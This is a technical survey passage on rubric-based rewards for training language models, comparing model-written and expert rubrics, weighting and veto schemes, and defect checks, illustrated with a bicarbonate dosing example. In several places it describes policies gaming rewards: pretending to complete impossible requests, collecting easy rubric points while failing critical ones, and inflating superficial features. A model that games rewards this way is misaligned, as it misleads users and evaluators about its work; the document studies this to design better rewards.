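A model writing from a single point of view may overlook whole aspects of quality. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. An ordinary model-written rubric gives its highest weight to listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy and history. No response of reasonable length could do this properly, so the rubric encourages the policy to pretend it has. A rubric pooled from several roles gives credit for saying that the request is impractical and offering a narrower analysis.

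In one method, a single model writes criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model reads the prompt and a sample response, writes three to seven criteria, and weights them from 1 to 3. A program then combines the five lists and deletes word-for-word duplicates.

Five lists contain more criteria than one, so the benefit might come from quantity alone. To test this, Fu and colleagues also had the model write five lists without assigning it different roles. They used Qwen2.5-3B both to write the criteria and to judge responses on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. It picked the better response in 45.1% of pairs with the lists written without roles and 55.1% with the lists from five roles, so the different roles helped, at least for a small model.

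Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the policy scored 32.1% with the five roles and 28.7% with a single role. The policy trained with the method from *Chasing the Tail* scored 27.0%, but they ran that method themselves. The absolute scores are probably not comparable with published ones, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter policy scored 25.6%, while Fu and colleagues note that many current models score zero on this test.

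Another way to get variety is to use different models. RubricHub, a 2026 dataset, combines criteria from several models and then refines them by comparing high-quality responses.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine pooling with contrast. They work at Handshake AI and published the method in October 2026. It begins with example responses, five from a strong model and three from a weaker one. The writer produces five draft rubrics, and a judge checks all eight responses against every criterion. For each criterion $c$, a program calculates

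$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

where $p_{\text{strong}}$ and $p_{\text{weak}}$ are the shares of verdicts in which the strong and the weak model's responses met the criterion. The draft with the highest average $e(c)$ becomes the starting point.

To find gaps in the rubric, the writer then takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers each requirement in the prompt. It also writes deliberately bad responses whose faults the rubric might miss, and a response designed to meet every criterion. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists what is wrong with these responses, and the writer turns the problems it lists into new criteria. Finally, the program removes any criterion with $e(c)$ below −0.10, and a model removes any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

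Tkachenko and colleagues used benchmarks with expert rubrics to compare each generated rubric's ranking of a set of responses with the expert rubric's ranking. Across their tests, *Rubricon*'s agreement with the experts was 9% higher than that of the best competing method. A policy trained on its rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competitor, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones.

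The method relies on the strong model's answers being better in every respect that matters. If strong models have a fault more often than weaker ones, such as writing too much, a criterion against that fault will have a negative $e(c)$ and the program will delete it.

### Showing the writer what experts wrote

A model can use rubrics that experts have already written as examples when it writes rubrics for new questions. For each new question, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) searches HealthBench for the 20 most similar questions and gives their physician-written rubrics to Qwen3-14B, which then writes a rubric in the same style.

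Dhole and Agichtein compared the model's criteria with the physicians' rubrics for the new questions. When the model was given only the question, it missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of what it wrote matched nothing in their rubrics. With the retrieved examples, both figures fell to about 41%, but the criteria became more repetitive, with the share of overlapping pairs rising from 13% to 17%. These percentages depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match, so the changes are more informative than the percentages themselves.

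In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric deducts 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres to free the baby's shoulders, because a woman in labour can't perform them on herself. The model working from the question alone wrote nothing so specific. Most of its criteria were sensible but general, such as listing the warning signs that require an emergency transfer.

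That rubric has a worse problem, which Dhole and Agichtein don't discuss. Its five negative criteria describe good behaviour. One assigns −5 points to a response that "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". This is the same confusion as in the bicarbonate pitfall. The five positive criteria add up to 17 points and the five negative ones to −17, so a judge that read them literally would give a perfect response a score of zero. A response that met the positive criteria but made all five mistakes the negative criteria were meant to penalise would get full marks.

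With the retrieved examples, the model made this error in only one of its five negative criteria. The error may help explain why, across the whole test set, the physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the question alone, but 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

Retrieval also raised the scores' rank correlation with those from the physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order. Randomly chosen physician rubrics gave 0.47. Much of the improvement therefore came from using similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein tested the rubrics only for grading, not for training a policy.

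### Training the writer and the judge together

The *OpenRubrics* writer and judge were trained separately on fixed examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start in much the same way with their method, Rubric-ARM, but then use reinforcement learning to adapt the two models to each other (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

The training data are pairs of responses with a known preference. The writer reads the prompt and produces a rubric, which the judge uses to choose between the two responses. The model being trained gets a reward of 1 if the judge chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. The judge and the writer take turns training, and each stays fixed while the other trains. The judge goes first because Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the learning signal early in training is noisier for the writer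 than for the judge.

On the same benchmarks, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, compared with 70.1 for the separately trained pair from *OpenRubrics*. Both used Qwen3-8B. When Rubric-ARM supplies the reward for a policy, the judge compares each response with a baseline response from the same policy, once in each order. The response gets a reward of 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both.

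The writer's reward depends only on whether the judge picks the right response. A criterion can therefore earn a reward even if it is false or makes little sense to a human reader, as long as it leads this particular judge to the right response. Anyone who chose rubrics because people can read and correct them should check the criteria the model writes.

### Model-written against human-written rubrics

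The most direct comparison comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by comparison with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
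| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, drawn from the reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics drawn from reference answers did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics, which should have had an advantage because rubrics from the same project graded the final test. The 1.1-point lead of the model-written rubrics is too small to mean much, since scores can shift by more than a point between similar runs. In another experiment in the same paper, o3-mini rubrics drawn from reference answers gave 37.2% on what appears to be the same training set.

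*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about 27 percentage points in favour of human-written rubrics, which seems to contradict this, but the study did not train a policy. It measured how often a judge picks the better of two responses when using its own rubric and when using a human-written one. With self-written rubrics, the best systems were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

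The test consists of 1,147 pairs of responses chosen to be hard. In many of them, the worse response is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. In others, the prompt implies requirements that the user never states, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two sets. The models also had to write their rubrics from the prompt alone.

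Both results can be true, because the models writing the rubrics had different information. The model whose rubrics matched the physicians' was given a trusted answer. The models in *RubricBench* had no such answer and had to work out what a good response would contain. The fairer comparison from RaR is therefore between the physicians' rubrics and those a model wrote without a reference answer, where the physicians' rubrics did better, 34.8% to 32.0%.

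That still leaves a gap of 3 points in one study and 27 in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs. If one comparison in ten during training were as hard as theirs, and both kinds of rubric did equally well on the other nine, a gap of 27 points would shrink to 2.7 overall. RaR's policies also learned from a single overall rating, which lets the judge use its own knowledge to make up for a missing criterion. The two gaps are also on different scales, since one is a difference in HealthBench score and the other a difference in a judge's accuracy.

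The choice of writer also matters. In another experiment without reference answers, Gunjal and colleagues tried six models as rubric writers. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, at 34.2%, within a point of the physicians' result. Rubrics from Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B gave 31.9% and 31.1%. All six writers are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models might close the remaining gap on HealthBench. It is less clear that they would close the gap in *RubricBench*, where more test-time computation brought rapidly diminishing returns when models used their own rubrics, but kept improving results when they used human ones.

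### When to bring in an expert

Expert time is best spent where the model lacks information. If a trusted reference answer exists, evidence from HealthBench suggests that a model can write the rubric about as well as a physician. The expert can then check the question and the reference answer, since a mistake in either, like the "immulcifiers", ends up in the criteria. Without a reference answer, there is more reason to have an expert write the rubric, especially when a good response depends on things the user didn't ask for.

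Having an expert correct a model's draft is a compromise between the two. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RUBAS* while training AI agents to use software tools safely. For 200 tasks, they compared human-revised rubrics with rubrics from three models. The overall patterns of scores were similar, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. The researchers attribute this to people fixing criteria that were too lenient or vague.

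GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the human-revised ones, with an average difference in scores of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the scores differed between versions by about as much (0.120). Loye and colleagues took this as support for using its rubrics in training. But they don't report training an agent on the human-revised rubrics, so it is unclear whether the stricter criteria would have made the agent safer.

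A draft can also mislead the person correcting it, which is why Sharma and colleagues kept models out of the drafting of ResearchRubrics. A reviewer can easily see that a criterion is too lenient, but is less likely to notice that one is missing. To reduce this risk, the expert can note what a good answer must contain, and what would make an answer dangerous, before opening the draft. For the bicarbonate question, a doctor's note might say "partial correction only, then repeat the blood tests". Comparing that note with GPT-4o's seven criteria would show that none mentions repeating the tests.

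## Setting weights and combining the verdicts

Suppose a third response to the bicarbonate question, answer C, meets every criterion except the one on dosing. It shows the formula, explains why the first dose should correct only part of the deficit, and warns against correcting too fast, but it recommends 400 mEq over the first four hours. The drug's label suggests at most 325 mEq for this patient. With RaR's weights, C loses 1.0 point out of 5.3 and scores 0.81, while the safe answer B scores 0.49.

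Rewording the dosing criterion to accept B's 100 mEq would raise B only to 0.68, still below C. The rest of the problem lies in the weights and the formula that combines the verdicts.

### What a weighted sum trades off

In a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this as an opportunity for reward hacking, because a policy can raise its reward by collecting the easy points. Giving the critical criterion a larger weight helps. The reworded dosing criterion now has a weight of 1.0, and B would overtake C if that weight were above 1.7. But the weight needed depends on how many other points are available, so it would have to change from prompt to prompt.

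A sum also treats the criteria as unrelated. C earns 0.7 for showing the calculation and then noting a lower, adjusted dose, even though the adjusted dose is too high. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes GEAR for such cases, a method that builds a graph of which criteria depend on which, adjusts the judge's scores to fit those dependencies, and then adds up the adjusted scores.

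*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a simpler option, which is to group related criteria and award their points only if the response meets all of them. For the bicarbonate question, the group might contain the dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning, worth 2.6 points together. C's score would then drop to 0.51. But B's would drop to 0.19, below the dangerous answer A's 0.38, because B's 100 mEq still fails the original dosing criterion. Grouping increases the harm from a badly worded criterion, since a response that fails it also loses the points for the rest of the group.

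### One overall score

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single rating, as in the best-performing version of RaR. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact. For example, it might decide that C's good explanation doesn't make up for its dose.

The drawback is that the rating doesn't show how the judge reached it. If C got 8 out of 10, a developer couldn't tell whether the judge missed the dose or noticed it and thought it minor. A ten-point scale also produces many ties among 16 responses. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes "brittle", and leave the choice to the developer.

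### Required, bonus and penalty terms

Mehta and colleagues divide the criteria into three sets: required ($C_{\text{req}}$), bonus ($C_{\text{bonus}}$) and penalty ($C_{\text{pen}}$). If $s_c$ is 1 when the response satisfies criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1-s_c)$$

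The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the bonus and the penalty. A response gains points for meeting a bonus criterion, and missing one doesn't lower the required score. It loses points if it makes the mistake described in a penalty criterion but gains none for avoiding it.

Under GRPO, this last distinction disappears. Adding 0.2 to a response's reward for avoiding a mistake and subtracting 0.2 for making it differ only by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. For any one prompt, the formula is therefore an ordinary weighted sum. In practice, it gives each set of criteria a fixed share of the reward, so a lone penalty criterion always counts for $\beta$, whether the rubric has five required criteria or thirty.

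For the bicarbonate rubric, the five Essential and Important criteria could be treated as required, the Optional one as a bonus and the pitfall as a penalty. A and B each meet two of the five required criteria and earn the bonus, so B leads by $\beta$, the penalty A receives for omitting the warning. With $\beta = 0$ they would tie. Mehta and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero in their instruction-following experiment, so it did not test the bonus and penalty terms.

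### Vetoes

A veto cancels a response's other credit when the response fails a particular criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, uses the simplest version, in which failing any mandatory criterion sets the reward to zero. The paper also shows that subtracting 1 for each such failure has the same effect if negative results are raised to zero. The weighted score never exceeds 1, so the penalty cancels all other credit.

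Developers differ on which failures should reduce the reward to zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on tasks that involve images, using a judge that can give full, half or no credit. After rescaling the scores within each group of responses, they set the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They do this so that strong performance on extras can't offset a failure on essentials.

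*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the veto for pitfalls. A response that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's points, but a confirmed pitfall cancels both the rubric score and the credit for a correct final answer. The lighter penalty for essential criteria is odd, because *V-Rubrics* tells the rubric writer that violating one makes a response "functionally useless". The veto doesn't apply if the judge's reply is missing or can't be parsed.

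The table shows how each rule would score the three bicarbonate answers, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$ for the bonus and penalty. For V-Rubrics, it includes only the rubric part of the reward.

| Rule | A (780 mEq) | B (100 mEq) | C (400 mEq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Dose, justification and warning as one group | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Required, bonus and penalty terms | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
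| Veto on the pitfall, as in V-Rubrics | 0 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Veto on the original dosing criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto on recommending more than 325 mEq | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Making the original dosing criterion a veto gives both A and B a score of zero. B previously lost 1.0 point because of the criterion's narrow wording, and now it loses its whole score. If A and B were the only responses in the group, GRPO would get no training signal from them. If the group also contained a perfect answer, training would discourage the safe answer exactly as strongly as the dangerous one.

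The pitfall veto separates A from B, but for the wrong reason. A fails because it omits a warning, so a version of A that recommended 780 mEq and included the warning would not be vetoed. A judge that took the published wording of the pitfall literally would veto B instead. Only the last rule in the table gives the right result for all three answers, because its veto describes the dangerous act itself and another criterion checks the exact dose.

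Judge errors also matter more under a veto. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained judged about 95% of individual criteria correctly. If it wrongly failed 5% of met criteria, a perfect answer judged on two essential criteria would lose its whole reward about 10% of the time.

Both image-based methods did better than rewarding correct final answers alone. Yu and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points in average benchmark score on three training sets, and Tian and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 points on general and academic benchmarks. But both methods also changed other parts of the reward, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the veto.

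### How much the weights matter

Gunjal and colleagues tested parts of their model-written rubrics by removing them, in the same HealthBench setup as their comparison with physicians' rubrics:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

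The version without labels did best, but this is weak evidence that labels do harm, because its lead over the full rubric is 1.6 points and the paper's two results for what appears to be the full rubric differ by 1.3. Given the table, these particular labels are unlikely to have helped much. Removing them may not have removed all weighting either, because a judge that gives one overall rating can still penalize a dangerous dose more than a missing formula.

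The 2.3-point gap between the full rubric and the essential criteria alone is the largest effect of removing criteria, which suggests that the less important criteria provide a useful signal. The gap may also reflect the number of criteria, since a shorter rubric gives more responses the same score.

Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for one model to predict another's mistakes, so the pitfalls may have been too vague to penalise anything. Confusing wording, as in the bicarbonate pitfall, may also be a cause. An average over 1,000 prompts is also a poor test of criteria meant to prevent rare but serious errors.

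Stated weights can also matter less than expected because the judge applies some criteria more decisively than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet it, minus the average score for those that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight multiplied by this gain.

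With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the rate of yes verdicts on responses that meet the criterion minus the rate on those that don't. Suppose the judge returns yes for 95% of responses that apply the bicarbonate formula and 5% of those that don't. The gain is 0.9, so the stated weight of 1.0 acts like 0.9. If the judge returns yes for 80% of responses that justify a partial correction and 30% of those that don't, the gain is 0.5, so the stated weight of 0.7 acts like 0.35. The formula then counts for more than twice as much as the explanation.

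Trying to correct this by rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the results worse in most of the tests. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though the researchers used the true verdicts to rescale. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the official weights supplied with their test rubrics. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights improved the ranking in four, worsened it in four and left it unchanged in two. This test favours equal weights, though, because it counts a response as better if it meets more criteria, regardless of their importance.

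Their results on yes-or-no verdicts are more useful for choosing a formula. A plain yes or no discards the information in a judge's confidence. The larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, put 84.9% of groups in exactly the right order with confidence scores, but only 62.8% with yes-or-no verdicts. Ties count as errors here and probably explain most of the drop, since the top-ranked response was truly one of the best about equally often with both methods (96.2% and 95.0%).

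When raw confidence scores are combined, one extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones. Fan and colleagues therefore cap the scores at a low and a high value, estimated separately for each group of responses. Across three training runs per method, policies trained with capped scores averaged 52.2 on WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, while those trained with raw scores averaged 45.8.

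### Checking weights against expert opinion

A developer can check the weights before training by asking experts which criteria are essential. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to simulate a panel of five experts and calculated two numbers from their votes.

One is the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and the number of votes. It is 1 if the two orders match and negative if the rubric tends to give more weight to less essential criteria. The other is the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion, meaning one that most of the panel called essential, and meets all the others:

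$$1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Aich and colleagues report the highest value among the core criteria, because that shows how cheaply a response can fail something important.

Suppose five doctors voted on the bicarbonate rubric like this:

| Criterion | Training weight | "Essential" votes | Score kept after failing only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dosing recommendation | 1.0 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Partial correction justification | 0.7 | 5 | 0.87 |
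| Avoid overcorrection risk | 0.9 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Bicarbonate calculation | 1.0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Patient data accuracy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Base deficit interpretation | 0.3 | 1 | 0.94 |

The rank correlation is 0.58, so the weights broadly follow the doctors' opinion, but the table shows exceptions. The formula has the same weight as the dose, although only two doctors think the formula is essential, and the reason for partial correction has less weight than either. A response can fail one of the first three criteria, which are the core ones, and still score up to 0.87.

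Aich and colleagues applied the test to 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional and command-line tasks. In 12 rubrics, the simulated panel gave every criterion the same number of votes, so there was no order to compare. Among the other 48, the average correlation was only 0.195. The correlation was negative for 10 rubrics, meaning that less essential criteria tended to earn more credit.

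These reversals are a reason to recheck the rubrics, but they don't prove that the human authors were wrong. The panel was a language model, and its votes may not reflect what the tasks needed. Five votes per criterion also produce many ties, so a correlation slightly below zero could arise by chance.

The score kept after a failure averaged 0.950. Any rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria gives the same figure, so the high average is not alarming in itself. The measure is most useful for comparing two sets of weights for the same rubric. It also ignores vetoes, so a rubric that cancels all credit for a dangerous dose would look as lenient as one that deducts a single point.

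Weights are worth checking separately because reading the criteria doesn't reveal bad weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from core criteria to the others without changing the text, the rank correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest setting, but 16 of their 17 other measures of rubric quality showed no significant change.

### Weights that follow the policy

Fixed weights can also become less useful as training changes the policy. A criterion no longer affects what the policy learns once every response meets it. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy keeps failing. It adjusts weights by group because failures on any single criterion are too rare to measure reliably. This can increase the weight of a faulty criterion that good responses fail. For example, if a policy kept recommending safe doses of 100 mEq, the resulting failures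 would add weight to the criterion that rejects them.

Rubric Response Theory (RRT) instead estimates how much each verdict reveals about a response's overall quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, introduced it in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (September 2026). Item response theory comes from educational testing, where questions differ in how hard they are and how well they separate strong students from weak ones. RRT treats criteria as the questions and responses as the students.

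It describes each criterion $j$ by two parameters. Difficulty, $b_j$, is the level of quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. Discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply that chance rises as quality improves. For a response of quality $z$, the chance of meeting the criterion is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A small network predicts both parameters from the prompt and the wording of the criterion. After each training step, RRT updates the network using the latest verdicts. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains a response's whole pattern of passes and failures, on the assumption that most responses are near average.

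For example, two criteria might both have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5. One response meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the second. If the criteria are worth equal points, summing the points gives both responses 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, RRT gives the first response 0.36 and the second −0.36, so they get different advantages in GRPO.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and measured the share of criteria its responses met. RRT averaged 1.7 points more than the plain weighted sum. It also beat by 0.8 points POW3R, which adjusts human-assigned weights according to how much the verdicts vary between responses. On medical and science criteria of medium difficulty or above, RRT led the weighted sum by 2.8 to 5.6 points. Its responses were also shorter.

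The plain-sum policy had trained directly on the kind of score the researchers measured, so the test did not favour RRT. But RRT's advantage did not carry over to other policies. RRT was 0.2 points behind the sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain might shrink in repeated runs.

RRT also ignores the importance that the rubric's author assigned to each criterion. It assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, and gives more influence to verdicts that track that quality closely. This could be dangerous for the bicarbonate question. If many well-explained answers recommended the wrong dose, as C does, the dosing verdict would be only weakly related to the verdicts on the other criteria. RRT would then give it less influence, however much the dose mattered to the patient. A developer could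 keep a separate veto for dangerous doses and use RRT for the remaining criteria, though Yazdani and colleagues didn't test that combination.

The stronger practical reason to use RRT may be that it saves time. Its parameters also indicate which criteria would reveal most about the current responses, so the judge can skip the rest. With about half the criteria judged, RRT's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the plain sum's score with all criteria judged. On the medical and science data, each training step took roughly a quarter less time than when the judge checked every criterion.

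## Checking coverage and redundancy

Changing the weights can't make up for a missing criterion. None of the seven criteria for the bicarbonate question mentions repeating the blood tests, so answer B gets no credit for recommending this, whatever the weights are.

In a 1989 chapter on validity, the psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two faults in tests. A test can leave out part of what it should measure, or its scores can depend partly on something irrelevant. For example, a mathematics test with wordy questions partly measures reading. The science rubric that rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers" also has the second fault, because it partly measures whether a model will make up chemistry.

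A rubric can also measure the right thing twice. In the bicarbonate rubric, the formula criterion and the step-by-step criterion reward the same arithmetic, so that arithmetic gets more weight than its importance to the patient justifies.

### Nine defects

Aich and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI built on these ideas to produce a list of nine rubric defects. They started with 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. Three experts criticised the first batch without a list of defects. GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into candidate defects, and the experts edited these and tried them on new rubrics. After four rounds, further rubrics revealed no new defects.

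| Defect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words with no objective standard | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | Facts to check, but no answer, source or procedure for checking them | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no list of the right totals |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion, which prevents consistent partial credit | One 10-point criterion for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
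| Missing criteria | A requirement in the prompt that no criterion covers | The prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | A stricter or narrower requirement than the prompt calls for | Insisting on one programming library when several would do |
| Redundant criteria | Two or more criteria for the same behaviour | "Clear writing", "Clarity of prose" and "Writing is easy to understand" |
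| Hackability | A response can get top marks by inflating something superficial | "At least 10 pros" and "At least 10 cons", with no check on relevance |
| Misaligned | A criterion that grades the wrong objective or assumes something false | Requiring academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for secondary matters make up for failing the main task | Five points for a memo's filename and one for its recommendation |

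The bicarbonate rubric has at least four of these defects. Its dosing criterion is rigid, its step-by-step criterion is both non-atomic and redundant, and it has no criterion for repeating the blood tests. The confusing pitfall is closest to "misaligned", but the list has no entry for a criterion whose wording and weight contradict each other.

### Checking a rubric step by step

Aich and colleagues automate their checks with GPT-5.5, but a developer could also do most of them by hand:

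1. Working from the prompt alone, list what a good answer must do and how much each part matters.
2. Ask several experts whether each criterion is essential.
3. Compare the list from step 1 with where the rubric's weight falls.
4. Look for criteria that measure the same thing, and check what would change without one of them.

A reviewer should list the task's content before reading the rubric, because someone who has seen the criteria may not notice what they leave out. Aich and colleagues have a model sort the content into five levels: core, adjacent, background, general and irrelevant. They then assign each criterion to a level. In one of their tasks, a review of how paramedics handled suspected heart attacks, the timing of the heart recordings is core content and the structure of the report is general. If most of the criteria for this task were general, the rubric would mainly grade report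 writing.

**Asking experts.** The second step uses the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe published in the journal *Personnel Psychology* in 1975. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

If four out of five experts call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 when all the experts call the criterion essential, 0 when half do, and −1 when none do.

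In the five doctors' imagined votes on the bicarbonate rubric, the dose and the reason for partial correction each have a ratio of 1. The warning has a ratio of 0.6, the formula −0.2, and the other three criteria −0.6 each. The average for the whole rubric is 0.09.

A negative ratio is a reason to question a criterion, but not always to delete it, since the less important criteria seemed to help in Gunjal and colleagues' training. The ratio also can't show that a criterion is missing, because experts vote only on the ones already in the rubric. For example, a rubric with only the dosing criterion would have a perfect average of 1.

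**Comparing importance with weight.** Suppose the doctors agree that an answer to the bicarbonate question has four objectives. The table compares the importance they give each objective with its share of the rubric's weight. For simplicity, each criterion counts towards only one objective.

| Objective | Importance | Criteria | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a safe dose for the first four hours | 40% | Safe dosing recommendation | 19% |
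| Explain the reasons and risks | 25% | Partial correction justification, overcorrection risk, base deficit interpretation | 36% |
| Repeat the blood tests | 20% | None | 0% |
| Work correctly from the patient's figures | 15% | Bicarbonate calculation, step-by-step calculation, patient data accuracy | 45% |

The rubric gives nearly half its weight to the patient's figures, which the doctors consider the least important part, and gives the dose less than half the weight it should have.

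Aich and colleagues condense this comparison into one number, which they call representativeness:

$$1 - \mathrm{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

Here $W$ is the list of importances and $A$ is the list of weight shares. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the table above, representativeness is 0.81. That seems high for a rubric that ignores a fifth of the task, so reading the rows is better than relying on the overall score.

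In the automated version, simulated experts rate every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. A panel like this might give high ratings to anything plausible, so Aich and colleagues also have it rate decoys, such as criteria from a neighbouring subject and generic statements about quality. The real criteria should score clearly higher than the decoys.

A program can find likely duplicates by converting each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the lists are. Aich and colleagues flag any pair of criteria with a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

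Flagging pairs of criteria with similar wording catches paraphrases but can miss criteria that reward the same behaviour in different terms. For example, "identifies and applies the formula" shares few words with "shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780". It can also flag criteria that only look alike, such as "recommends about 150 mEq" and "recommends no more than 325 mEq". A person should therefore review each flagged pair. If removing one criterion would change only the points and not what the rubric measures, that criterion is redundant.

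A criterion that depends on another is not necessarily redundant. A JSON response has to be valid before a program can look for the required fields, but a valid response can still lack those fields, so both checks are useful.

The step-by-step criterion in the bicarbonate rubric fails this test. Its arithmetic repeats the formula criterion, and its requirement to note a lower dose mostly repeats the one about partial correction. Dropping it reduces the total weight from 5.3 to 4.6:

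$$r_A = \frac{2.0}{4.6} \approx 0.43 \qquad r_B = \frac{2.6}{4.6} \approx 0.57$$

Deleting the criterion raises both scores, because both answers had failed it, and B's lead hardly changes. The deletion matters more for other responses, because the arithmetic now determines 22% of the reward instead of 32%.

Filling the gap helps B more. If the developer adds the criterion "Recommends repeating the blood tests after the first dose" with a weight of 0.7, the total returns to 5.3. Only B meets the new criterion, so A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.62, which nearly doubles B's lead.

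### How well the checks find known defects

Aich and colleagues tested their measurements by deliberately damaging the 60 expert-written rubrics in which they had found some reversed weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced defects by rewriting, merging or duplicating criteria, and a program created gaps by deleting them. Each of the 720 damaged versions had one of eight defects, which affected half of the criteria in 480 versions and a quarter or three quarters in the other 240. The researchers tested the ninth defect, miscalibrated weighting, separately.

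For each of the 480 versions, they calculated how much 17 measurements differed from their values for the undamaged rubric. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the defect from these differences. On tasks not seen in training, the classifier was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Counting each of those pairs as a single defect raised accuracy to 89.4%.

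They also showed the rubrics to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to name the defect directly. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Two thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned had a different defect or none.

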